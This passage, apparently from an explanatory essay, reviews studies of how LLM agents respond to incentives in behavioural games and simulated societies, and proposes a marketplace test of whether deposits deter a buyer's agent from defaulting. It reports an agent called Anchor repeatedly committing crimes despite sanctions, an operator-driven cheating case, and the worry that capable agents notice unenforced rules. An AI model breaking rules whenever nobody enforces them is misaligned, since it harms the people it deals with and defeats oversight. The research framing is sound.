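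Only one of twelve models, the only one trained to reason, set its limit at the level the new payment required. Two others moved their limits part of the way, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even when this meant taking 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40. In a separate game, one model cooperated 58 percentage points less when the two actions appeared in the opposite order, even though the payoffs were unchanged.

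In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found a related failure in the Qwen 2.5 family. The models cooperated more when a public goods game had no fixed end, as a rational player might. But when told which round was the last, they did not contribute less in that round, even though nobody could retaliate afterwards. They seemed to identify the type of game without working out what its rules implied.

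Both studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are far behind the leading models of late 2026. Stronger models may follow incentives more closely. That would make sanctions more predictable, but it could also make them more necessary, since an agent that calculates well will notice when nobody is enforcing a rule. The behaviour of o1-mini is consistent with this, though it is only one model.

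Even an agent that understands a penalty may have no reason to avoid it. In one study of a simulated society in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Across the sanctioned agents, the median time from a sanction to the next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. The sanction therefore added to g in the deterrence condition, and increasing the sanction might have made matters worse.

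A marketplace could test whether fines deter a buyer's agent before relying on them. It could run mock auctions in which defaulting saves £200 and vary the deposit from £50 to £400. If the agent follows the incentive, it should stop defaulting once the deposit passes £200. The marketplace could then keep the deposit the same and reword the rule. An agent that reacts to the wording but not to the amount needs clearer instructions more than a larger deposit. Like a test at admission, this one would not guarantee later behaviour.

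If the agent does not respond at all, the marketplace can suspend it and send the bill to its owner. The owner can rewrite the profile, which no fine on Anchor could have done. Sometimes the owner is also the real offender. In another study in *Guardrails Between Agents*, an operator was behind the cheating, so a penalty aimed at the agent would have missed the person responsible.
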